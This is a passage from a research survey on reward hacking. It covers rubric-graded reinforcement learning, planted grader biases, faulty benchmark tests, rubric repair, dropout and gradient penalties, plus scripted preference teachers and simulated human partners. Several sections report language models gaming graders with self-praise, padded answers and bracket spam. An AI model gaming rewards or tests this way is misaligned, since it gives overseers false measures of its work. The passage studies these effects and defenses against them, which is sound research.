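Towards the end of the medical run with the weak grader, almost two-thirds of the new credit it gave was for criteria that the whole panel considered unmet. The panel's score for the model rose from 0.25 to 0.38 and then slipped to 0.36, while the weak grader's score kept rising until training was nearly over. Larger versions of the model, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, followed the same pattern.

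The decline also appeared on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by doctors. Under the weak grader, the model's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. Under the strong grader, it reached 0.319 and finished at 0.316.

Language models sorted the 53,447 wrong credits from all four runs by cause. In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the grader accepted an answer that met only some of them. In 35%, the grader gave credit for something the answer never stated, such as the reason for a recommendation. In the remaining 29%, it accepted a related idea or the right general topic instead of the specific claim. The strong grader gave about a seventh as many wrong credits as the weak one, but the three causes made up nearly the same proportions. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that these mistakes are general to rubric grading rather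 than specific to one model.

The panel members are also language models, so the researchers checked them against medical and science experts on about 3,200 criteria per field. They measured agreement as the average of the F1 scores for passes and fails. In medicine, the unanimous panel scored 80.5, GPT-OSS-120B 80.2 and GPT-4o-mini 76.3, and the science results were similar. The strong grader therefore matched the experts about as well as the panel did, and some of the 15–21% of its credits counted as mistakes may be the panel's errors. The evidence against the weak grader is stronger, because it agreed less with the experts and the HealthBench score also fell. But the experts judged answers from older GPT-4 models, using other rubrics, and the researchers ran each training set-up only once.

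### Planting a bias to watch a model find it

In ordinary training, nobody knows in advance which of a grader's quirks a model will exploit. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, get round this by planting a quirk themselves. In their test environment, CHERRL, released in June 2026, the reward is

reward = ordinary rubric score + 0.5 × b,

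where b is 1 if a second grader finds the planted feature in the answer and 0 if it doesn't. The ordinary score serves as the measure of quality, so any gap between the two numbers comes from the planted bias.

The researchers tried four features: particular words, a blessing, praise of the answer itself, and a fixed layout. They trained Qwen3-4B, another small open model, with each feature on an instruction-following dataset and on HealthBench, and hacking appeared in six of the eight runs. They dated its start to the point where the gap was large and the feature was common among high-scoring answers, which ranged from step 68 to step 478.

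The model tended to exploit a feature sooner the more closely it was already associated with good answers. In the first 60 steps on the instruction-following data, the odds of finding the favoured words were 1.09 times as high in successful answers as in unsuccessful ones. Hacking with those words began at step 116. The ratio was 0.86 for the fixed layout, where hacking began at step 301, and 0.53 for self-praise, where it began at step 478. This may be because rewarding good answers also reinforces whatever else those answers contain. Six runs are too few to establish this, but if it is true, a model would first exploit the quirks that are hardest to notice because they resemble good work.

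Self-praise was the most damaging planted bias. On HealthBench, the untrained model scored 42.8, a model trained without a planted bias scored 47.4, and the one trained to praise itself scored 36.1. On a test of following instructions, the scores were 31.7, 33.3 and 23.7, respectively. But on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers, the self-praising model from the instruction-following runs scored 10.5, while the one trained without a planted bias scored 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's judge also gives higher scores to some of the same patterns. If so, using a second model to check the results is a poor safeguard.

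A planted bonus for one feature is a simpler incentive than the mixture of small preferences in a real grader. The ordinary score also comes from a language model, which has its own biases. In the two runs without hacking (blessings in the instruction-following data and the fixed layout on HealthBench), the feature may have been too rare for the model to discover in time.

### Tests that fail correct solutions

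Software tests are written rules too. A program applies them exactly, so grader leniency is not a problem, but they can still be the wrong rules. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 programming problems from real software projects. Like τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents, it scores each attempt only as a pass or a fail.

In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these problems, chosen because models often failed them. The Decoder and Epoch AI, a research institute, report that at least 59.4% of the audited problems had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. The share among the other 362 may well be lower, since models usually solve those. OpenAI also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training, and concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

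The two faults can reinforce each other. A model that has memorised the project's original fix may reproduce details that the tests check for, while a model that produces a different, correct fix fails. If developers used such tests as a training reward, this correct fix would earn zero, the same as a program that does not run. Training would then favour guessing what the tests contain over solving the problem.

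### Better grading, worse answers

A strong grader does not correct for what the rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues compared a medical model's answers before and after training with GPT-OSS-120B as the grader. The three panel models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they judged by the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they judged without it.

The judges without a rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

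| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Only completeness improved, and these rubrics mostly reward completeness. About 90% of their weight is for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a kind of formatting, and 9% is for avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the model went from meeting 27.6% of the "include" criteria to 42.5%, while the share of "avoid" criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average answer grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778.

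When answers to the same prompt met more of the "include" criteria, they made more claims and more false claims, but the proportion of false claims hardly changed. These are correlations, and the researchers did not train a model on more balanced rubrics to see if the problem went away. Balanced rubrics would also be hard to write, because an author can list the facts that belong in an answer about fever but not every false statement someone could make about it.

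The judges' instructions may have strengthened their preference for the untrained model, which makes that preference weaker evidence. They had no rubric for each prompt, but they were told in general to score an answer that listed many items and got several wrong below a shorter, fully accurate one. That is close to a description of the two models being compared. No doctors or patients compared the answers, and some might accept a long answer for the sake of completeness. The drop in factual correctness is harder to attribute to taste.

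### Repairing the rubric before training

Somebody would probably notice the missing dose if they tried to write a bad answer that earned full marks. RubricArmor, which Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present in *Rubric Armor*, automates this test. A language model writes a rubric for a prompt. The same model, now instructed to act as an attacker, writes an answer meant to meet every criterion but fail the task. If the grader gives the answer full marks and a separate judge confirms a serious flaw, a repair step rewrites the rubric so that the answer loses points. A reviewer then checks that the new rubric keeps the valid criteria. The cycle runs for up to seven rounds and stops early if three rounds in a row produce no accepted change.

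In one of the paper's examples, the prompt is about the capital of France, and the first rubric checks only that the answer names Paris. An answer that places Paris in Asia gets full marks, so the repaired rubric also checks the geography.

Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on nine sets of paired answers in which the better answer was already known. Rubrics written in one go gave the better answer the higher score 70.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method and 77.1% for RubricArmor. RubricArmor's accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacker only described possible flaws instead of writing out bad answers, and to 72.8% when it wrote answers without deliberate flaws. The rubrics hardly grew, from an average of 4.4 criteria to 4.7 on one group of tests, so the gain came from better criteria.

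The researchers also trained three small models on rubrics from each of five methods. RubricArmor's rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, including all those that correct for the length or style of answers. This suggests that the models were not just writing longer answers, but it is only indirect evidence about reward hacking. Unlike Mahmoud and colleagues, Yang and colleagues did not track the training grader against a stronger one. The same language model also serves as attacker, judge and repairer, so if it misclassifies a false claim as true, it will probably miss it in all three roles.

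### Changing the rules at every step

A fixed rubric lets a model exploit the same criteria throughout training. Many criteria, such as "well-organized", also recur across prompts, so a model that learns to open every answer with a tidy list earns the same points on each of them. To counter this, *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes a random part of each rubric at every training step. It scores all answers to the same prompt on the same remaining criteria to keep the comparison fair.

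Suppose one answer beats a rival by 4 points on a single criterion, and another beats it by 1 point on each of four criteria. With the full rubric, both lead by 4. If dropout gives each criterion an even chance of being left out, both lead by 2 on average. But the first answer's lead is either 4 or 0, while the second's is between 1 and 3 in seven cases out of eight. Dropout makes the reward for a single trick erratic, which should slow the model in learning that trick. Yang and colleagues give this as their motivation for the method but do not claim to have shown that it explains the results.

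They trained models with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Every 20 training steps, a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the models' answers to separate test prompts. The scores below are those Sonnet gave to an eight-billion-parameter model.

| Field | Dropout | Best score | Average, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | None | 31.2% | 28.2% |
| Medicine | About half the criteria | 31.5% | 30.1% |
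| Science | None | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| Science | About half the criteria | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. The best scores with and without dropout were close, so in science, stopping at the right moment without dropout would have produced a better model than using dropout and training to the end. In medicine, dropping about 60% of the criteria was slightly worse than dropping none.

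The smaller gains may be chance, because nearly every result comes from one training run. The exception is a four-billion-parameter medical model that the researchers trained twice with half the criteria dropped. It averaged 26.2% in one run and 23.1% in the other, against 23.2% without dropout. A variant that drops similarly worded criteria together did better in all six comparisons the paper reports, by 0.8 to 2.8 points. With the earlier pair of runs, it would have done worse in one of them. The seven-point gain in science is much larger than this variation.

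Stopping training at the right moment requires a way to recognise it. The stronger judge in these experiments costs about 20 times as much as the training grader. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no second grader. They put the rubric in the model's prompt, have it write answers, and compare the probabilities it assigns to those answers with and without the rubric. The closer the two probabilities are, the more of the rubric's requirements the model has absorbed. In all four of their runs, this measure rose and fell with the panel's score (correlation of at least 0.91) and peaked within 100 steps of it.

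However, the signal cannot measure what a rubric omits. In the medical run with the strong grader, the signal kept improving until the end of training, yet the judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model.

### Avoiding rewards that depend on a trick

A trick that fools a grader often works only in a precise form. A wrong answer might earn top marks with one odd arrangement of brackets and low marks with any other. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use this to steer training away from such tricks. The gradient is the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters raises the reward fastest, and its length measures how steep the rise is. Their method maximises

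expected reward − γ × (length of the gradient)²,

where γ sets the strength of the penalty. Training then favours flat regions, where small changes to the model make little difference to its reward.

The experiments trained two small Qwen2.5 models on school mathematics problems. In some runs, a program compared the final answer with the correct one and also rewarded the required format. In others, a language model that had been given the correct answer judged the work. For comparison, the usual safeguard is a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, which here is the model before training. The table gives accuracy on test problems. Before training, accuracy was 3.0% for the smaller model and 37.5% for the larger.

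| Safeguard | Exact check, smaller model | Exact check, larger model | Model as judge, smaller model | Model as judge, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| Reference policy | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

Without a safeguard, the larger model lost almost all its ability when a language model judged its answers during training. Models filled their answers with brackets and invented HTML tags, and the judge wrongly gave these answers high scores even though it had the correct solution. The gradient penalty prevented most of this damage. It also helped a little with the exact check, where training without it overemphasized format. But for the larger model, an exact check with no safeguard still worked better than a judge with the gradient penalty.

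The theory behind the method assumes that similar answers have similar true value, which is doubtful in mathematics, where one wrong digit can ruin a solution. Ackermann and colleagues also warn that the penalty could steer a model towards a flat region where the reward is high but wrong. They did not observe this, but they did not test rubrics with many criteria either. The fever rubric probably contains such a region, because it gives the long answer full marks whatever dose it recommends. Small changes to the dose leave the reward the same, so the penalty does not steer the model towards a safe dose.

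## Scripted teachers: hand-written rewards that imitate human judgements

Researchers who develop methods for learning rewards from preferences often test them without human judges. They take a simulated task that already has a hand-written reward, hide that reward from the agent, and have a program, called a scripted teacher, compare clips of the agent's behaviour. The simplest scripted teacher adds up the hidden reward over each of two short clips and chooses the clip with the larger sum.

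### Why a program replaces the judge

A single human label is cheap. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues paid contractors to compare clips of one or two seconds. Each comparison took three to five seconds, and the researchers estimated that 5,000 labels would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage.

Human labelling takes longer when experiments are repeated, because an agent produces new clips as it learns and every training run needs new labels. To find out which parts of their method mattered, Christiano and colleagues tested six altered versions of it on simulated robots, with five runs of each version and 700 labels per run. They used a scripted teacher because labelling the 21,000 comparisons for just one robot would have required people to watch clips for 18 to 29 hours.

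Because researchers know the reward function behind a scripted teacher's labels, they can also measure how much of that reward the trained agent earns, compared with an agent trained directly on it. They have no access to a real person's reward function, as Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) point out in *B-Pref*.

### Six teachers and one pair of clips

Lee and colleagues thought it unrealistic to test only with a teacher that always picks the larger sum. Their benchmark, B-Pref, has two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, and its teacher can depart from this ideal in five ways. For a clip of H steps with rewards r₁ to r_H, the teacher computes a weighted sum

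S = γ^(H−1) r₁ + … + γ r_(H−1) + r_H

and chooses clip A over clip B with probability

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(S_A − S_B))).

This is the Bradley-Terry model with two added settings. As before, a larger β makes the choices less random. A γ below 1 gives less weight to the early steps, as a person might if they mainly remembered how a clip ended.

Three more settings are not part of the formula. The teacher can reverse its label with probability ε to imitate accidental errors. It can declare a tie when the unweighted sums differ by less than a threshold. It can skip a pair when both sums fall below another threshold, because neither clip shows the desired behaviour.

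Suppose the parcel robot earns a point for each metre it moves towards the customer, and each clip has four steps. In clip A the robot rolls 4 metres, then 2, then stands still for two steps. In clip B it stands still for two steps, then rolls 2 metres, then 3. The two thresholds below are invented, and the other settings come from Lee and colleagues.

| Teacher | Setting | Calculation | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
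| Oracle | β unlimited, γ = 1 | 6 > 5 | A |
| Noisy | β = 1 | 1 / (1 + exp(−1)) = 0.73 | A in 73% of cases |
| Mistaken | ε = 0.1 | 6 > 5, then one label in ten reversed | A in 90% of cases |
| Myopic | γ = 0.9 | 2.92 + 1.62 = 4.54 against 1.8 + 3 = 4.8 | B |
| Indifferent | Tie if sums differ by less than 2 | 6 − 5 = 1 | Tie |
| Skipping | Skip if both sums are below 7 | 6 and 5 | None |

On this pair, the noisy and mistaken teachers behave similarly. But if clip A led by 10 points instead of 1, the noisy teacher would choose B about once in 22,000 comparisons, while the mistaken teacher would still choose it once in ten. Christiano and colleagues expected people to make mistakes occasionally even on obvious pairs, so they designed their learning algorithm on the assumption that one answer in ten was random.

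The effects of these settings also depend on the scale of the reward and the length of the clip, which have nothing to do with people. Rescaling the reward changes how often the noisy teacher errs, as it does for any Bradley-Terry judge. A myopic teacher with γ = 0.9 gives the first step of a four-step clip about 73% as much weight as the last, but in a 50-step clip the first step gets only about 0.6% as much.

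Lee and colleagues trained agents with two leading algorithms, ten times per condition. The agents did fairly well with teachers that never gave a wrong label, and often did badly with the noisy and mistaken ones. For a four-legged robot, teachers that declared ties or skipped pairs were more useful than the oracle, which always chose a side. Each departure from the oracle has a plausible human motive, but the values 0.1 and 0.9 look like convenient round numbers rather than measurements. Lee and colleagues changed one setting at a time and acknowledge that perhaps no single departure matches a real person exactly.

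### Human labels against scripted labels

Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots on eight tasks with 700 human labels each, and compared them with robots trained on 350, 700 or 1,400 scripted labels. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as scripted ones to equally efficient, except on one task, in which a four-legged robot called Ant had to walk. Human labels worked better there because the researchers had asked the labellers to prefer clips where the robot was standing upright, which helped it learn. The hand-written reward also had a bonus for staying upright, but it was less useful.

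The results on seven Atari games were similar. On most of them, 5,500 human labels worked as well as, or slightly worse than, the same number of scripted labels, and often about as well as 40% fewer scripted labels. In Q\*bert, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, people tended to reward any progress towards overtaking another car, and the resulting agent did better than one trained directly on the game's score with the same kind of algorithm.

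This comparison favours the scripted teacher in two ways. First, the original robot rewards deducted points for large motor forces, which nobody can see in a video, and the researchers removed that penalty beforehand. Second, they measured success by the hidden reward, so a human judge who disagreed with that reward for a good reason would have counted as an inefficient teacher. The human results for the robots are also less certain, because each comes from a single run, while the scripted results are averages of five.

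Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, compared human labels directly with scripted ones. The researchers judged pairs of three-second clips, and a scripted teacher labelled the same pairs using the benchmark's reward. The two disagreed quite often on every task. In one pair, a simulated ant had to get through a maze. The script chose the clip in which the ant was nearer the goal, but the human judge chose the other because the nearer ant had flipped over. In another pair, the script did not account for a two-legged walker falling.

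Some of this disagreement arises because the judges had written instructions to mark down an ant that had fallen, even if it was closer to the goal, and a walker that was about to fall. A better hand-written reward could include such rules. These examples therefore show that the benchmark's reward omits criteria people can easily put into words, but not that no formula could capture human judgement.

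The choice of teacher can also change which method looks best. Kim and colleagues trained three kinds of reward model on both sets of labels: a simple network that scores each step separately, a network with a memory of earlier steps, and their own Preference Transformer, which also learns how much each step matters. The table gives average scores on hopping and walking tasks, where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is expert behaviour, as measured by the benchmark's reward.

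| Reward model | Scripted labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Simple network | 79.6 | 62.4 |
| Network with memory | 85.6 | 71.0 |
| Preference Transformer | 80.1 | 83.7 |

The network with memory performed best with scripted labels, and the other two were almost tied, but Preference Transformer was clearly best with human labels. Kim and colleagues conclude that tests with scripted teachers can be misleading.

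Chance may account for part of the change, because results on these tasks vary widely between runs. An, Zuo and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*, trained Preference Transformer on the same human labels for one of the hopping datasets and got an average score of 59.7, where Kim and colleagues had reported 84.5. They also left out the maze tasks because of what they describe as a crucial bug in the simulation.

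An and colleagues compared three methods using both scripted and human labels. Their own method, which learns a policy from preferences without a reward model, scored about the same with either, as did Preference Transformer combined with the learning algorithm that Kim and colleagues had used. Preference Transformer combined with another algorithm, CQL, did much worse with scripted labels than with human ones, whereas the simple network in the table above did better with scripted labels. Because the difference varies by method, researchers cannot treat scripted labels as just an easier version of human labels, or correct for the difference by subtracting a fixed amount from every score. An and colleagues do not explain the drop with CQL, but they warn against treating the two kinds of label as interchangeable.

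A newer method shows a smaller gap. In *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the average score over seven datasets was 78.6 with scripted labels and 75.5 with human labels, some of which came from four people with no background in robotics. The largest difference was on a walking dataset, where the score fell from 108.1 with scripted labels to 90.8 with human labels. On a hopping dataset, the score was slightly higher with human labels. Two of the seven datasets have identical scores and spreads listed for scripted labels, so one of those entries may be a copying error.

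### Summed reward or regret

All the scripted teachers above judge a clip only by the rewards inside it. Knox and colleagues proposed regret instead, and in their delivery task it described people's choices somewhat better. To compute it, let V\*(s) be the highest return an agent can still get from state s. If actions have predictable results, then

regret = V\*(start) − (sum of rewards in the clip + V\*(end)).

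Regret is zero when every action in the clip is the best available, and positive otherwise.

Suppose the parcel robot loses 1 point per step until it reaches a customer five steps away, so V\*(start) = −5. In one clip it takes two steps forwards, and in another it takes two steps back.

| Clip | Sum of rewards | V\*(end) | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps forwards | −2 | −3 | −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 |
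| Two steps back | −2 | −7 | −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4 |

Both clips have the same total reward, so a noisy teacher that adds up rewards would choose each with probability 0.5. If the teacher applied the Bradley-Terry formula to regret instead, it would choose the forward clip with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−4)), or about 0.98. Most people would presumably choose the forward clip too.

The choice between the two models also affects what a learner can learn from the labels. Adding 2 points to every step raises both sums by 4, so a teacher that compares sums gives the same labels as before, even though the robot's best policy is now to never reach the customer. These labels fit both rewards equally well, however many the learner receives. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited labels based on regret would identify a reward with the same best policies as the one used to produce them. They also prove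 that labels based on summed reward lack this guarantee in several situations, including when the labels contain no noise.

Using regret to model human judgements means assuming that judges can recognise good behaviour, which is harder for someone who doesn't know the task. It also means assuming that they value good decisions over good luck. If somebody wins with a lottery ticket that was a bad bet, buying it scores well on summed reward but is still a mistake under regret. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge in either way, depending on their training and on how the question is presented in the interface.

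*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) says that summed reward remains in use partly because it is simpler and much research already builds on it. The paper proposes using training and interfaces to lead people to compare clips in the way the algorithm assumes, instead of changing the model.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) suggests why algorithms that assume people judge by total reward often work even when people judge by regret. In that case, the algorithm learns how much each action loses compared with the best one. An agent that always takes the action with the smallest loss behaves optimally, so the mistake can be fairly harmless.

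Most scripted tests cannot reveal such a mismatch, because the algorithm assumes that the judge adds up rewards and the scripted teacher does exactly that.

### Correct labels, wrong reward

A learner can draw the wrong conclusion from a scripted teacher's labels even when the teacher applies the true reward without noise. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, showed this on three simulated tasks: moving a robot arm to a target, feeding a patient with a spoon, and scratching a patient's itch. They recorded runs of varying quality by adding random actions to a well-trained policy, labelled 52,326 pairs of runs with the true reward, and trained a neural network to predict the labels.

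| Task | Accuracy on new pairs | Success when trained on learned reward | Success when trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The learned rewards scored these failing policies higher than the successful ones, so the fault was in the rewards, not in the agents' training.

In most of the recorded feeding runs, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. Moving it backward therefore usually brought it closer to the mouth, and the network learned to reward the backward movement. An agent that optimised this reward moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head. In the reaching task, good runs happened to involve slightly faster joint movements, so the agent folded its arm and spun. Tien and colleagues call this causal confusion, because the learned reward relies on something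 that accompanies success in the data without causing it.

The number of labels is a poor guide to how much behaviour the data covers. Just 324 runs yield 52,326 pairs, and more comparisons among the same runs would not add any clips of a spoon behind somebody's head. Measuring accuracy on new pairs would not expose this gap either, since those pairs come from the same kind of runs.

Removing irrelevant measurements from the network's input helped a great deal in the reaching task. It did not in the feeding task, because the reward depends on the misleading quantity, the spoon's position relative to the mouth. For scratching, neither more data nor a larger network was enough. Performance rose sharply only when the researchers gave the network a ready-made feature that recorded whether a scratch had occurred.

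Tien and colleagues also tried four of B-Pref's imperfect teachers. The policies became much worse, but accuracy on new pairs stayed high, and with the noisy and skipping teachers it was at least as high as with the oracle. Skipping had helped the four-legged robot in B-Pref, so the effect of an imperfection seems to depend on the task and the method.

Human judges would run into the same problem, because it comes from the choice of clips. One remedy is to keep asking for labels while the agent learns, so that a judge sees the spoon behind the head and can mark it down. When Christiano and colleagues instead collected all the labels at the start, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies.

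### How recent work justifies scripted labels

Scripted teachers are still common in 2026, usually because they allow controlled experiments. Dong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice*, describe labels from a hidden reward as standard practice for that purpose. Their model has to adapt to new tasks from a few comparisons, so it is trained on many different tasks, each with its own labels. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, who use preference labels to repair hand-written rewards, also used a scripted teacher for this kind of control.

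Other researchers add noise to make the teacher more lifelike. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) simulates several users who weight three features of a robot's behaviour differently, then adds B-Pref's noise at two levels, which change 16% and 28% of the labels. The paper says this is meant to resemble real people more closely, and that earlier studies often added noise to make scripted labels more credible. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) instead scales the hidden reward so that the average preference probability is 0.9.

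Claims that scripted teachers are realistic need checking. *ABC-Align* (2026) uses a reward with 20 randomly weighted features and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. It describes about 30% of the pairs as ambiguous and calls this a realistic level of disagreement. But if the features and weights are drawn as the paper describes, the rewards of two items typically differ by about 6, so the noise would reverse only about one label in 40.

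The same paper includes a teacher with a deliberate bias, which may be closer to how people differ from a script. Random errors tend to cancel out with enough labels, but a person who dislikes seeing an ant on its back disagrees with the script in the same direction every time, so more labels only make that disagreement clearer.

Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, found that a hand-written reward agreed with people about drone stunts 60.7% of the time, when chance would give 50%. That is less agreement than in the study of simulated users, where even the heavier noise left 72% of the labels unchanged. They still used the hand-written reward to generate synthetic labels and to score their methods. Their new method reached 88.4% of the score achieved by training directly on the reward, and the standard method reached 55.2%. This is good evidence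 that the new method is better at recovering a hidden reward, but a high score on a reward that people agree with so seldom is weak evidence that they would like the flying. Merk and colleagues also used human labels and flew the resulting stunts on a real drone.

Researchers can avoid scripted labels without recruiting anyone by reusing old human ones. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) uses labels that Kim and colleagues and An and colleagues collected in 2023. The hopper and walker sets from partly trained agents have 500 pairs each, and the other sets have 100. The judges were specialists who followed written criteria, so methods tested on these labels have to match the choices of a few experts rather than the public's.

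## Agents driven by hand-written rewards as models of human behaviour

Before the parcel robot operates among real people, its owner may want to train or test it among simulated pedestrians. These pedestrians have to walk, hesitate and get in the robot's way, whereas a scripted teacher only compares clips. She could write a reward for what she assumes pedestrians want (say, 10 points for reaching the shop, minus 1 for each second and minus 50 for a collision), train agents on it and use the agents as stand-ins for people. This requires no recordings of people, and the agents can react to situations that no recording contains.

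The method assumes that people want what the reward measures and that they pursue it in much the same way as a trained agent does. Researchers have tested both assumptions, mostly in a cooking game and in simulated traffic.

### A cook who expects a perfect partner

In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) used a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a small kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and serve it, which earns the pair 20 points. Each game lasts 400 steps.

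Programs that play board games often learn by self-play, in which an agent trains against copies of itself. In a cooperative game, self-play in effect uses a reward-maximising agent as the model of the human partner. A wrong model does little harm in a competitive game but can do more in a cooperative one. In one of the paper's competitive examples, a program picks a move with a predicted score of 3 points, but gets 7 because its human opponent replies badly. In the cooperative version, the predicted score is 8 points, but the program gets 1 because its human partner replies badly.

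For comparison, the researchers trained a network to imitate people's moves in about 16 recorded games per kitchen, then trained an agent to score as highly as possible alongside this imitation. They trained a second imitation on separate recordings to stand in for the human in tests. Self-play agents did very well with copies of themselves, but with the imitated human they struggled to match even a plain imitation agent. Agents trained alongside the first imitation did much better.

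The researchers then recruited 60 people online and paired each with one type of agent in all five kitchens. The agent trained with a human model outscored the self-play agents in three kitchens and roughly matched the best of them in the other two. The overall difference was statistically significant but smaller than in simulation, perhaps because people worked out what the self-play agents were doing and adapted.

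Self-play agents behaved in ways that people had to adapt to. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the agents usually acted as if everyone would move in one direction, and kept bumping into people until the people gave way. In a kitchen with two pots, the agents used only the top one, so an agent might stand waiting for a person to serve soup from the top pot while that person was filling the bottom one. Self-play agents also predicted people's moves poorly.

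The participants were presumably trying to serve soup too, so the reward was probably not at fault. There are several good ways to work in a kitchen, and the agents had learned one of them. A reward can therefore describe people's aim correctly and still produce a poor model of what they do.

Human data may not be the only remedy. The model trained to imitate humans behaved more randomly than a self-play partner, so training with it may have helped just by exposing the agent to more situations. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely but could not rule it out, and some later results support this explanation. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) paired four agents with 25 people in the ring-shaped kitchen. Only the agent trained with partners that followed deliberately different conventions scored higher than an expert human partner, and the difference was barely significant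 (p = 0.045).

### People who would rather cook tomatoes

All these simulated partners try to maximise the game's score, though in different ways. In *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023) questioned the assumption that partners maximise the score, using a kitchen where the cooks can make onion soup or tomato soup for 20 points each. Tomato soup cooks faster, but the tomatoes are so far away that onion soup is the better choice overall.

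An existing method, fictitious co-play, trains a pool of self-play agents and then trains a final agent to work with all of them and with their earlier, less skilled versions. In this kitchen, every agent in the pool learned to cook only onions, so the final agent did too. When a person started a tomato soup, the agent added onions, and the mixed soup was worth nothing.

Yu and colleagues' method, Hidden-Utility Self-Play, fills the pool with partners who want other things. It has four steps.

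1. The designer lists events that a cook might care about, such as picking up a dish, putting a tomato in a pot or serving soup. For each step of the game, a list of numbers φ records which events occurred.
2. A program draws random weights w for the events. Each draw defines a hidden reward, R_w = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … , which only the simulated person receives.
3. For each hidden reward, the program trains a simulated person to maximise it, alongside a partner who maximises the ordinary score. Different weights often lead to the same behaviour, so the program counts how often each event happens and keeps the simulated people whose counts differ most.
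4. A final agent trains with partners drawn at random from the pool. It maximises the ordinary score and has a memory, so it can infer from a partner's earlier moves what that partner is likely to do next.

Suppose one draw of the reward weights gives a cook 5 points for a tomato in the pot, −5 for an onion in the pot and 1 for serving soup (these weights are invented). Making and serving a three-tomato soup earns the cook 3 × 5 + 1 = 16 points, while a three-onion soup earns 3 × (−5) + 1 = −14. The cook will fetch tomatoes however far away they are, and an agent that trains with this cook can earn points only by helping with tomato soup or at least keeping onions out of the pot.

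The final pool had 36 partners, half with hidden rewards and half trained on the ordinary score. Paired with a scripted cook that only puts tomatoes in pots, the new agent averaged 278 points, while agents trained with the three competing methods averaged between 16 and 23. Paired with Carroll and colleagues' models imitating human players, who had only ever cooked onions, the new agent scored slightly higher than the others at best.

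Yu and colleagues also recruited 60 volunteers aged 18 to 30 and divided them among five kitchens. The volunteers first played freely and ranked the agents by helpfulness, and they clearly preferred the new agent. They then tried to score as highly as possible. The table shows results from this second stage in the two kitchens with tomatoes.

| Measure | New method | Three competing methods |
|---|---|---|
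| Tomato kitchen: wrong ingredient added to a pot with tomatoes | 0.21 per game | 0.37–0.41 |
| Tomato kitchen: tomato correctly added to such a pot | 1.41 per game | 0 |
| Tomato kitchen: score with people who preferred onions | 340 | 325–344 |
| Kitchen with three pots: score | 383 | 317–324 |

In the tomato kitchen, the new agent could help people who wanted tomatoes while losing almost nothing with those who preferred onions. In two of the three onion-only kitchens, all the methods scored about the same.

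These results show that training with varied partners helps an agent work with people, but not that any of those partners resembles a person. The agent only needs to have encountered behaviour close enough to a person's during training. For instance, the gain in the kitchen with three pots came with much more use of the middle pot, which the competing agents mostly ignored. Random rewards may have produced partners that used that pot more, whether or not the rewards matched anyone's preferences.

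The method also depends on the designer's list of events. If a person prefers to stay out of the other cook's way, weights on onions or dishes can't capture that preference. The simulated people also don't change during play, while real participants learn as they play.

### Drivers made from formulas

Other road users are the main reason developers of self-driving cars need simulated people. The most common choice is the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula from 2000 that involves no reward and no training. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, give the acceleration of a car at speed v as

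dv/dt = a[1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s\*/s)²],

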